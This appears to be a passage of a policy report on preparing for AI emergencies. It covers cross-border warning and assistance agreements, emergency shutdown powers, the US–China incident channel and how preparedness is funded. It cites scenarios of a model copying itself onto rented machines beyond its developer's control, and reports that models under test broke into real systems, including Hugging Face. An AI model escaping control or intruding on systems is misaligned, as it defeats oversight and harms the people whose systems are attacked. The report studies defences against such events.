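Leading AI companies publish safety policies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and largely neglect what happens when prevention fails. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set clear triggers for stronger safeguards and specify who decides. The companies also promise to hold back a model if they can't provide the required safeguards. But holding back the model achieves nothing in the worked case, because it is already running on someone else's machines.

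Mengesha lists several emergencies for which the policies lack explicit triggers and procedures. One is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so it is unclear how dangerous it is. Another is a cyberattack that disrupts a biology laboratory's safety systems. A company that plans for cyber and biological risks separately might miss the connection.

Mengesha makes a reasoned argument but does not score a defined sample of policies against a checklist. The company documents he cites date from 2023 to 2025, and his reference for DeepMind's policy is to a Meta document. Companies may also have unpublished internal incident plans. Still, the RAND team independently found that company frameworks lacked a consistent approach to escalation, so the gap is probably real, though nobody has measured its size.

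Mengesha traces the gap to incentives. A company that pays for standby staff or slows a release bears the cost itself, while the benefits go to everyone, including its competitors. Executives may also prefer vague promises, because a precise public trigger limits what they can do later.

His remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file how they would respond to them, at what point and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. In the worked case, it might discover a year in advance that the second cloud company would refuse to search without a court order, while the developer's plan relied on its help.

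As support, Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much money was needed. This is only indirect evidence for a registry, because a registry would show participants what the others intend to do but not where the real danger begins.

Companies could still file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Mengesha suggests that participants post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This might backfire, since a company could protect its money by setting its trigger so high that nothing would ever meet it. The authority would therefore have to review the triggers as well as the promises. A small first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a government could try it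 before deciding whether to make the scheme compulsory.

### Emergency powers and how they go wrong

The argument for emergency powers is that somebody needs the authority to overrule a company that refuses to act, as one does on day 2 of the worked case. Without a law, the government can only try to persuade the company, and a company that fears being sued by its customers has good reason to wait for an order.

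A proposed amendment to the UK's cyber bill would let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed it with the support of 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI, TechRound reported. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). By then, ministers were exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

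A kill switch would be less useful than its name suggests. Britain can close a data centre in Manchester but not one in country B. Kelly's article also raises British firms' reliance on foreign technology, which a kill switch would not reduce. Ministers could also harm the people they mean to protect if they switch off a system that a hospital depends on.

Automatic shutdowns can also go wrong because a large number of checks produces many false alarms, even when errors are rare. Suppose software checks 50,000 large cloud accounts every day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. That is one false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. Customers may put up with this if each alarm pauses a single account for ten minutes while somebody looks at it, but if each one closes a data centre, the government will soon turn the software off. Gruetzemacher accepts that this makes circuit breakers generally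 unsuitable for the most drastic measures, and wants those measures to require very strong verification and the highest political approval.

Officials can also abuse a power that works as intended. In *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, Martin (2026) describes another set of amendments to the cyber bill that would let ministers order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop using a supplier. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company receiving the order to discuss it. A supplier that never learns about a ban can hardly challenge it in court. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that a further clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

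Some secrecy is justified, since a public order on the first night could warn whoever took the model. But that reason usually weakens within days, and the law can require the order to be published once the reason is gone. Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to correct, because the people who could point them out don't know about them.

The best protection is probably to match the safeguards to the damage each order could do. One possible arrangement is:

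| Order | Who signs | Expires after | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over information about a suspect account | Duty official | 7 days | A judge reviews it within a day |
| Isolate one customer's machines | Head of the lead agency | 72 hours | A judge must approve any extension |
| Suspend a model across the country | Minister | 7 days | Court review; report to a parliamentary committee |
| Shut down a group of data centres | Prime minister | 48 hours | Parliament must approve any extension |

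The short deadlines require officials to justify a shutdown again once they know more, so a mistaken order ends by default. But an order could also lapse while a copy of the model is still running, so the lead agency should start preparing its case for an extension on the day the minister signs. The law should also guarantee compensation for customers who lose money through a mistaken order, which would give the cloud company one less reason to hesitate at hour 6.

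## Agreeing in advance how countries will warn and help each other

A government cannot enforce its national plan in other countries. Country A cannot order a cloud company in country B to isolate a stolen or runaway model, so it needs B to promise beforehand to help. Country C would need the same promise if its hospitals came under attack from computers in B.

Governments can promise to warn each other, share technical facts, help each other, and refrain from dangerous activity. Each promise is usually more burdensome than the one before, so a country that insists on all four in a single treaty may get none.

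### From warning to restraint

Countries give up less by warning each other than by helping in other ways. If country B's duty officer tells country C that machines in B are attacking hospitals, B reveals little except that something has gone wrong on its territory, and the main drawback for B is embarrassment.

Technical facts are harder to share because the recipient could use them in its own attacks. To help C block the attack, B might have to hand over the attack code and explain which flaw it exploits, and C's hackers could then use that flaw against another country or group. Governments sometimes keep such flaws secret for their own use. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked computers around the world, relied on a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and then lost.

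Help requires people, money and legal powers as well as information. B has to order a company to cut off a paying customer at a foreign government's request, or lend specialists it may need at home the next day. C takes a risk too, since foreign experts who repair its hospital networks will learn how those networks work.

Restraint is the hardest because a government has to go for years without something it wants and trust its rivals to do the same. A promise not to build certain models is worth little unless others can check it, and checking means inspecting what states most want to hide. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that neither leading power would accept this at present. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders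 having access to confidential model weights.

The order is a fairly good guide to what is possible between rivals, but it can change between close allies, who may lend each other engineers more readily than they reveal an unpatched flaw.

### What countries agreed after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout. Five months later, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties.

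| | Convention on Early Notification | Convention on Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An accident at a reactor or other listed facility releases, or may release, radioactive material that could endanger another country | A country needs help with a nuclear accident or radiological emergency, wherever it began |
| Main duty | Tell the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where | Decide promptly whether to give the help another country requests, and on what terms |
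| Further duties | Send details of the cause, the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures, and keep them up to date | Tell the IAEA which experts and equipment could be available |
| What remains optional | Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons | Giving any help at all |
| Practical arrangements | Contact points that answer at any hour | Rules on who directs the helpers, who pays and who is liable |

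The notification treaty requires countries to provide both a warning and technical facts. The assistance treaty is weaker, since a country that receives a request only has to answer it. Governments agreed on both within months of Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, but neither treaty stops a country from running a dangerous reactor. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the accident. It covers only civil nuclear power plants and relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties.

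Countries have used the assistance treaty even when no radiation crossed a border. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, opened a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and spread radioactive caesium through the neighbourhood. Four people died. Brazil asked for help under the treaty, and foreign doctors and radiation specialists came. The IAEA has since set up a standing register for the experts and equipment that the treaty requires countries to list, and more than 30 countries have registered teams they could send.

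Notification has worked less smoothly. A week after the Fukushima accident began in 2011, the head of the IAEA flew to Tokyo to ask for faster and fuller information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government admitted to being the source. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so a government could argue that the duty to notify did not apply.

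### Where AI differs

The ruthenium case also shows the most important difference between nuclear accidents and AI incidents. Radiation gives itself away, so other countries knew about the release even though nobody had reported it. A government that is thinking only of its own interests will warn others if:

*q* × *L* > *g*

Here *q* is the chance that others will find out about an accident anyway, *L* is what the government loses if they catch it hiding the accident, and *g* is what it gains by keeping quiet. Suppose keeping quiet saves £100 million and being caught costs £500 million. The government is then better off warning others if *q* is above 20%. *q* is close to 100% for a large reactor accident, but it might be 5% for a model that has copied itself onto rented machines, in which case the government is better off keeping quiet.

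Governments could raise *q* by protecting whistleblowers and by requiring developers to report the same incident to every country where they sell. The same calculation is much less favourable for agreements on restraint, because a country that secretly builds a more powerful model than its rivals might gain far more than £100 million.

A reactor also stays in one place and has a licence, whereas anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model. Inspectors have agreed units for measuring a radioactive release but none for a model's escape. The 1986 treaties deal mainly with accidents, while many AI emergencies will involve criminals or hostile states, and a warning may reveal to the attacker what the defenders know.

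The IAEA was also nearly 30 years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, so governments already had a place to negotiate and an office to receive warnings and requests for help. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the agency with part of the treaties' success. Several bodies study AI risks or test models, but none has a role like the IAEA's.

The practical arrangements carry over much better. Contact points staffed day and night, a list of available teams, and rules on command and costs would be just as useful in the hospital attack. Governments can set these up without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

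### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss warning each other about AI incidents. They had held no official AI talks since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), but when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He left chip export controls out of the talks, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

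Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. Other promises are known only from one side's account or from what an official told an audience.

| Subject | What the United States said | What China said | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November 2026 | In both governments' published lists |
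| Incident channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | In both governments' published lists |
| Military crises | Agreed to speed up work on crisis communications | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | A promise to write an agreement |
| Misuse of AI | Bessent spoke in May of a protocol to keep the best models from terrorists | The leaders agreed to prevent misuse and abuse together | Each side's own account |
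| Fast warnings about serious incidents | Bessent described them in a speech on 10 November | The published list mentions only the channel | Speech |
| Military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | Xi has called for AI to stay under human control | Bessent's account |

China's account comes mainly from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports the foreign minister's remarks about misuse. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the claim Bessent made after a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included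 it.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet late that night, but the paper's description still seems fair because a fact sheet is not binding.

The written part is also very short. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's list calls it AI throughout. Even the name could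 cause trouble, since an American official might reasonably wonder whether a fairly ordinary hacking agent counts as an "SI incident".

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, under a memorandum whose annex specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. The AI channel needs a similar annex that lists the contacts' names, hours and languages and gives a few examples of incidents that each side would report.

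An alert system between the United States and China should be useful because an American official who sees an attack coming from a Chinese model can ask whether Beijing knows about it before assuming that Beijing ordered it. But each side may suspect that a warning is a trick, or withhold one that would reveal a weakness in its own laboratories. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts nevertheless see room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, where criminals can harm both countries.

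The channel doesn't directly help C, which isn't party to it. If a US developer discovers that criminals are using its model against C's hospitals, the United States has agreed to a channel for telling China, but C needs its own arrangement for receiving such warnings.

### The UN Dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Most countries' best chance to take part in international talks on AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly resolution that set it up lists topics such as safe systems, gaps in capacity and human rights, but has no separate item for emergencies. The resolution asks the co-chairs to summarise the discussions, but a summary cannot oblige one country to answer another's call.

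Wilkinson and colleagues worry that UN negotiations, which seek consensus, tend to settle on whatever the least willing country will accept. They still see the Dialogue as a good place for governments to explore draft agreements informally. They also suggest that the UN's technology office write its own procedures for cross-border AI incidents. The office can adopt procedures within its mandate without waiting for a treaty. It could at least keep a list of whom to call in each country, though it could not force them to respond.

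China's new World AI Cooperation Organization is not an emergency service either. Its work priorities do not include emergency response, though it could train duty officers in countries that have none. The United States is not a member, so the organization also has no direct way to bind the American developers whose help C may need.

### CIGI's convention and safety protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues at CIGI, a Canadian think tank, start instead with restraint. They propose a framework convention, a treaty in which countries agree on aims and principles before negotiating separate protocols on particular problems. The UN's climate convention works this way. They list nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's benefits to its military use, and would begin with one on public safety, covering AI weapons and loss of control.

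The safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the whole world:

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | What countries would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | Anything, unless a country's own laws forbid it |
| 2 | Manageable | Development and use under licence, to common standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nothing, until better safety measures bring the risk down |

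Five institutions would run the system. A council of governments would make the political decisions, such as where to set the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would estimate how risky each kind of AI system is. An agency would set licensing standards and check that countries follow them. The joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to train and run AI systems too dangerous for licensed companies, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

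Scientists would often disagree about which tier a system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend taking a reasonable range of estimates and relying on the most cautious ones. Suppose the council limits licensed systems to a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the usual ceiling for severe core damage at a nuclear plant. If reasonable estimates for a new model run from one in a million to one in 5,000, the commission would use one in 5,000. That is twice the limit, so the model would go to the joint laboratory. This approach gives developers a good reason to improve the science, but also to argue that the most pessimistic scientist is unreasonable. The commission would find that dispute hard to settle because there is so little evidence about catastrophes.

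The plan can adapt to how AI develops. If AI progresses slowly and safety research goes well, nearly everything stays in the lower tiers and the laboratory has little to do. The same institutions can tighten the rules without a new treaty if progress is fast and control methods fail.

The plan's main weakness is that the most powerful countries would have to give up the most. Tier 3 would take the best models away from the companies that build them, and monitoring would require the kind of inspection that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the plan needs technology that isn't ready and cooperation that may be unprecedented. They would let a core group of countries start, but without the United States and China, that group would leave out most frontier developers.

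The protocol also leaves a gap for emergency planners. Its three suggested obligations are to prevent unacceptable systems, follow common standards and cooperate with checks, but it doesn't suggest a duty to warn other countries about an incident or to help them respond. A government that liked the plan should add both duties, especially since they are much easier to negotiate than the other three.

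### A compact that relies on buyers

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, makes a narrower proposal than CIGI's. Its Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would leave national laws in place and add shared minimum safeguards and arrangements for prevention, monitoring and response. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the safeguards aim to prevent an irreversible loss of human control and AI systems that enable weapons of mass destruction.

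The argument for the Compact is that governments are already converging on safety tests before release, protection for model weights and incident reporting. The evidence is mixed. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites laws that Brazil and South Korea have passed, while the Strategic Foresight Group describes both countries as still developing legislation. Similar laws also don't necessarily oblige countries to warn each other. A and C could both require developers to report incidents within a day without A having any duty to pass the report on to C.

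At the launch in Geneva in July, Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, suggested that countries could agree on a register of dangerous incidents and a threshold for high-risk models, ICT4Peace reported. The threshold would be 10^26 to 10^27 calculations during training. The register is a good idea and fairly cheap. The threshold needs more work, because a model trained with 5 × 10^26 calculations would count as high-risk if the threshold were 10^26 but not if it were 10^27. A developer with a more efficient training method could also build an equally dangerous model while staying below either figure.

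The Compact's most original idea is that countries that buy AI can use licences, insurance requirements and government contracts to set conditions for its sale, even if they build none themselves. The Strategic Foresight Group calls this demand-side governance. For example, C's health ministry could buy only from developers and cloud companies that keep a contact on call at night and preserve their logs when asked.

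This gives C a promise it can enforce without negotiating with A. But the developer may leave a small country's market rather than comply, so several buyers would have to set the same conditions. The method also fails against criminals who download an open-weight model, since they buy nothing in C.

### Does a crisis help?

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on binding global rules may have to wait for an AI crisis, because in normal times the leading powers gain too much from competing. After a disaster, doing nothing may become worse for them than cooperating, but only for a while, so governments should have draft treaties and capable institutions ready. They say that this is second best and that nobody should want a crisis.

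The drafts would settle the scope, main duties and language in advance and leave optional parts for governments to adapt to the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down certain gases used in refrigerators. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to act on it. The example shows the value of having a draft, but it supports only half of their argument because no sudden crisis led to the amendment.

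In a paper for CIGI, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want countries to adopt a convention as soon as possible, partly because governments that face a sudden AI crisis might adopt "ill-considered or counterproductive responses". For example, a frightened government might shut down systems that hospitals depend on, or blame a rival before it knows what happened.

Both claims can be true. The three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied contain some evidence for each:

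| Crisis | What was ready | What countries agreed afterwards | What went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and a forum of regulators | A stronger Financial Stability Board; the Basel III rules on banks' capital | Some governments acted alone; poorer countries had little say in the new rules |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A new cyber centre in the UK; no international body in charge | Very little | Hospitals shut down systems without timely advice |
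| Covid-19 | The World Health Organization and its binding regulations | The Pandemic Agreement, with weak commitments on money and vaccines | Countries improvised separately and competed for vaccines |

The financial crisis is the best example in support of Chatham House's argument. More than $2 trillion in assets disappeared, regulators understood roughly how the trouble spread, and they already had places to meet. Within a few years they had set capital rules that most major financial centres follow. But Wilkinson and colleagues go too far when they say that all the major economies faced bank failures, since the big banks in Canada and China, for example, survived. CIGI's fear also came true. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts overnight, without consulting its neighbours. Savers moved money out of British banks to get the guarantee, and the cost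 of rescuing the Irish banks helped push Ireland into an international bailout two years later.

Of the three, WannaCry is the most similar to the hospital attack. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world roughly $8 billion. A patch had been available for two months. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that the software checked, which did not require a treaty. Britain reorganised its cyber response afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that the attack produced minimal international rules because no institution had authority or a prepared procedure. They also say it helped to clarify which targets are off limits to states, although UN experts had drawn up those norms in 2015, two years before the attack.

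Covid-19 is the strongest evidence against the view that prepared texts and institutions lead to cooperation. By official counts it killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. Governments already had a binding duty to notify, an international body to receive the notifications and a formal way to declare an emergency. The World Health Organization declared one in January 2020, but countries then acted on their own. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the organisation's lack of enforcement powers, the politics around experts, and the dispute over where the virus came from. If they are right, having a text and an institution ready is necessary but far from sufficient.

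They conclude that crises lead to good agreements when the harm falls on all the major powers, the cause is clear, people trust the experts, and institutions already exist. An AI emergency may fail to meet most of these conditions. The hospital attack and the case of the model on rented machines both look more like Covid-19 than like the financial crisis. The hospital attack harms C, D and E but not A and B. In the case of the model on rented machines, nobody knows for days whether a thief or the model itself is to blame.

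Three cases cannot show how often crises lead to agreement, especially since the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. Events since March 2026, when the Chatham House report was published, also count slightly against the report's argument. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel in September without a catastrophe, though several companies had disclosed over the summer that models under test had broken into real systems. Near misses may be enough to get governments to agree on warnings, but nothing so far suggests that they are enough to bring about restraint.

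Either way, it makes sense for countries to negotiate agreements on warning and help now, and to keep draft agreements on restraint ready for later. The smaller agreements will be worth making even if no crisis ever makes a larger treaty possible.

### An agreement that B and C could sign

C could propose a short agreement to B, where the rented machines are, without waiting for the UN or for the United States and China. The agreement would have separate parts so that B could accept some and refuse others. The terms below are invented, but several follow the 1986 conventions.

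| Part | What B and C promise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The duty officer calls within an hour of an agreed trigger, even if the cause is unknown; a call is not an admission of fault | Embarrassment is the main reason for silence |
| Technical facts | Each sends suspicious network addresses and code samples at once, and details of an unpatched flaw within 72 hours; the other may use them only for defence | The software's maker gets a little time to write a patch |
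| Help | B isolates the machines within two hours of a verified request, or refuses and gives its reasons; it has the logs kept for 90 days | A quick refusal lets C try something else |
| Command | C directs any specialists that B sends | The Assistance Convention has the same rule |
| Liability | C compensates any customer whom B cuts off by mistake at C's request | B and its cloud companies have less reason to hesitate |
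| Restraint | Cloud companies in both countries check who is renting large amounts of computing power | This is mild enough to accept, and it makes attackers easier to trace |

Countries B and C should agree to help each other, because the hospitals affected in the next incident may be in B. If C has little help to offer in return, it may have to pay B, or join with countries D and E so that B signs one agreement instead of three.

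Allies could go further and set up joint teams. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest basing them in the international network of government AI institutes, whose staff already test models together and know people at AI companies. Governments would have to give the network a new mandate and find people who can travel abroad at a few hours' notice.

Before signing, B should check that its law allows an official to isolate a customer's machines at a foreign government's request. It should also have C's duty officer place a test call at three in the morning.

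## Raising the money

Little of the money that funders now give to AI safety would pay the salaries of the duty officer who answers C's test call at three in the morning and the specialists she would wake. Most of it goes to research on making models safer, and some of the largest sums are pledges with no date.

### Why governments put it off

When a country prepares, much of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a desk that passes warnings between governments costs $3 million a year and saves each of ten countries $1 million a year. Together the countries gain $7 million a year, but a country that pays the full cost itself loses $2 million a year, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

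Success is also hard to see. If a warning reaches the hospitals in time and their staff patch the flaw, nothing happens, and the finance minister sees only a team that spent the year waiting. Voters may make preparation even harder to fund. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

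Interest usually peaks just after a disaster and then fades, which is a problem for work that needs staff every year. For AI, this fading is so far a prediction, because interest and funding have been growing quickly.

### Who pays now

Announcements about AI safety money often mix up three stages. A funder pledges money when it promises a sum, commits it when it approves a grant to a particular recipient, and pays it later, sometimes over several years. Announcements rarely cover the recipient's spending after that.

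The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. In March 2026 Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", the Foundation's name for helping society cope with AI's risks. Some months later Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, put the resilience grants that the Foundation was finalising at more than $130 million, for work on biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people. The Foundation is giving about as much for health datasets alone; *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) puts that figure at more than $125 million. The Foundation also promises $25 billion "in the years ahead" for curing diseases and AI resilience together.

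OpenAI itself made the second pledge. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from 3 September 2026, promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. Operators of essential services in the United States come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). In a case like the hospital attack, a hospital could use the tools to find and patch the flaw before attackers exploited it. But it couldn't use a software discount to pay night-shift staff, and a $1 million discount may cost OpenAI much less than $1 million to provide.

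Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is much further along. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and training new people, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The four AI grants it names total more than $308 million. The largest, $160 million, is for alignment research, and the other three also go to research organisations. Its biosecurity grants, which total over $150 million so far in 2026, may include more preparation for emergencies, but it gives no breakdown.

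Government money follows a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff and leads an international fund for alignment research with other governments, companies and charities. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, puts the first round of grants at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. In February 2026 GovConExec reported that a second round should open that summer. The institute now lists applications as closed and thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An emergency desk that relied on such grants would have to close during a year-long gap between calls, which a research group could wait out.

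The leading developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint fund of just over $10 million with several philanthropists in October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the latest grants went to 11 projects out of more than 100 proposals. All 11 are research projects, such as tests of whether AI agents could help with cyberattacks.

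| Funder | Sum | Date | Stage | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million | First round, announced February 2026 | Committed | Research on safer models |
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $351 million | 2025 | Committed | Research and training new people |
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Partly committed, partly forecast | Research and training new people |
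| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150 million | 2026 so far | Committed | Biological risks of all kinds |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | At least $1 billion | March 2026, for the following year | Pledged | Medicine, jobs, communities and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | 2026, after April | Being finalised | A mixture of research and preparation |
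| OpenAI (the company) | $1 billion, largely in subsidised tools and support | September 2026 | Pledged | Cyber defence of essential services |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | December 2025 | Paid to grantees | Research on safer models |
| Founders Pledge | $156,770 | Undated | Committed | Research on emergency response |

The last row shows the smallest amount and is the only one wholly about responding to AI emergencies. Founders Pledge gave the money to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect early warning signs and work with companies to contain an incident. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed over 2,000 times as much to its AI work. Comparing one grant with a month of giving is a little unfair, but closing the gap would take many more grants like this one.

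The line between research and preparation isn't always clear either. Coefficient Giving is giving more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and responders will need people who can do that. The OpenAI Foundation is also giving $17.2 million to a project that tests wastewater and nasal swabs for signs of engineered outbreaks. That is clearly preparation, and it would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

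### Why nobody knows the total

No reliable figure exists for what the world spends on preparing for AI emergencies. The largest headline figures add up to about $27 billion ($25 billion from the Foundation, $1 billion from the company and $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for 2026), but most of that has no date, recipient or fixed split between AI and medicine.

Adding programmes' funding together can also count the same money twice. For example, Canada's AI Safety Institute paid for four researchers' projects as part of the British-led Alignment Project (Amii, 2026), so those grants could be included in both programmes' totals.

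Other spending is missing altogether. The cyber team that would go to a hospital in country C is probably funded from the interior ministry's budget, under a heading that doesn't mention AI. Companies rarely publish what their incident teams cost, and intelligence agencies keep most of their budgets secret. Researchers would get a better count by starting with one country and asking each body in its response plan how many people it could send and who pays them.

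### Money for the countries with least

Two proposals at the UN would help poorer countries, though neither was designed for emergencies. In September 2026 Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who co-led the safety theme of July's Global Dialogue, called for a trust fund to let governments, researchers and civil-society groups with little money take part in such talks. They compare it to the UN climate panel's fund, which relies on voluntary contributions and pays for experts from developing countries to travel to the panel's meetings.

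Such a fund would be cheap. At $6,000 a person, bringing two people from each of 100 countries to a meeting would cost $1.2 million. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but a country can fill its seat with a diplomat who already lives there and knows nothing about AI. The fund would do more for preparedness if it paid for the people who would answer the phone in an emergency, so that they could meet their counterparts beforehand.

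The other, much larger proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which would build up skills, data and computing power in developing countries. A UN advisory body suggested it in 2024. The secretary-general, António Guterres, set out voluntary ways to finance it in 2025 and gave a target of $3 billion in February 2026. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish the fund as a way to expand financing for AI infrastructure.

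A country can reasonably ask for more computing power, but computing power alone does not make it better prepared. It could receive a new data centre and still have nobody who can investigate an attack on its hospitals. If governments create a fund to meet such requests, they should reserve a small part of it for incident teams from the start, because taking money away from other projects later will be harder.

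### How the Pandemic Fund raised its money

Governments have recently tried to pool money for another kind of global emergency, pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which began work in September 2022, gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. The idea went through the G20, a group of large economies whose finance ministers gave the fund much of its early support.

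The World Bank and the WHO had estimated that international funding for pandemic preparedness fell short by $10.5 billion a year. The new fund raised about $2 billion in voluntary contributions from governments and foundations, enough to cover around 6% of the shortfall over three years. It approved its first grants in July 2023, three and a half years after the WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency. If a voluntary fund raised only this much after a pandemic that killed millions, one for AI emergencies that haven't happened yet will probably raise far less.

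The way the fund makes decisions is more encouraging. Its board has 21 votes. Contributing governments have nine, governments of countries eligible for grants have nine, civil-society groups have two and foundations have one, so the donors cannot outvote everybody else. The World Bank looks after the money, so governments did not have to set up a new institution to do it. WHO experts help judge the applications.

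An AI fund could copy the voting rules and find an existing bank to hold its money. It would have more trouble judging applications, because AI has no equivalent of the yearly reports that countries make to the WHO. The fund might therefore have to pay for the first assessments itself.

The G20 may again be the best place to start. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay note that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, recently warned G20 finance ministers that AI is a new threat to an already shaky financial system. So many institutions depend on the same few models and cloud companies that a single weakness could spread quickly. Finance ministers control budgets, and they may find a threat to their banks more believable than an AI model escaping human control.

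### Five ways to pay

| Source | Speed | Stability | Fairness | Independence |
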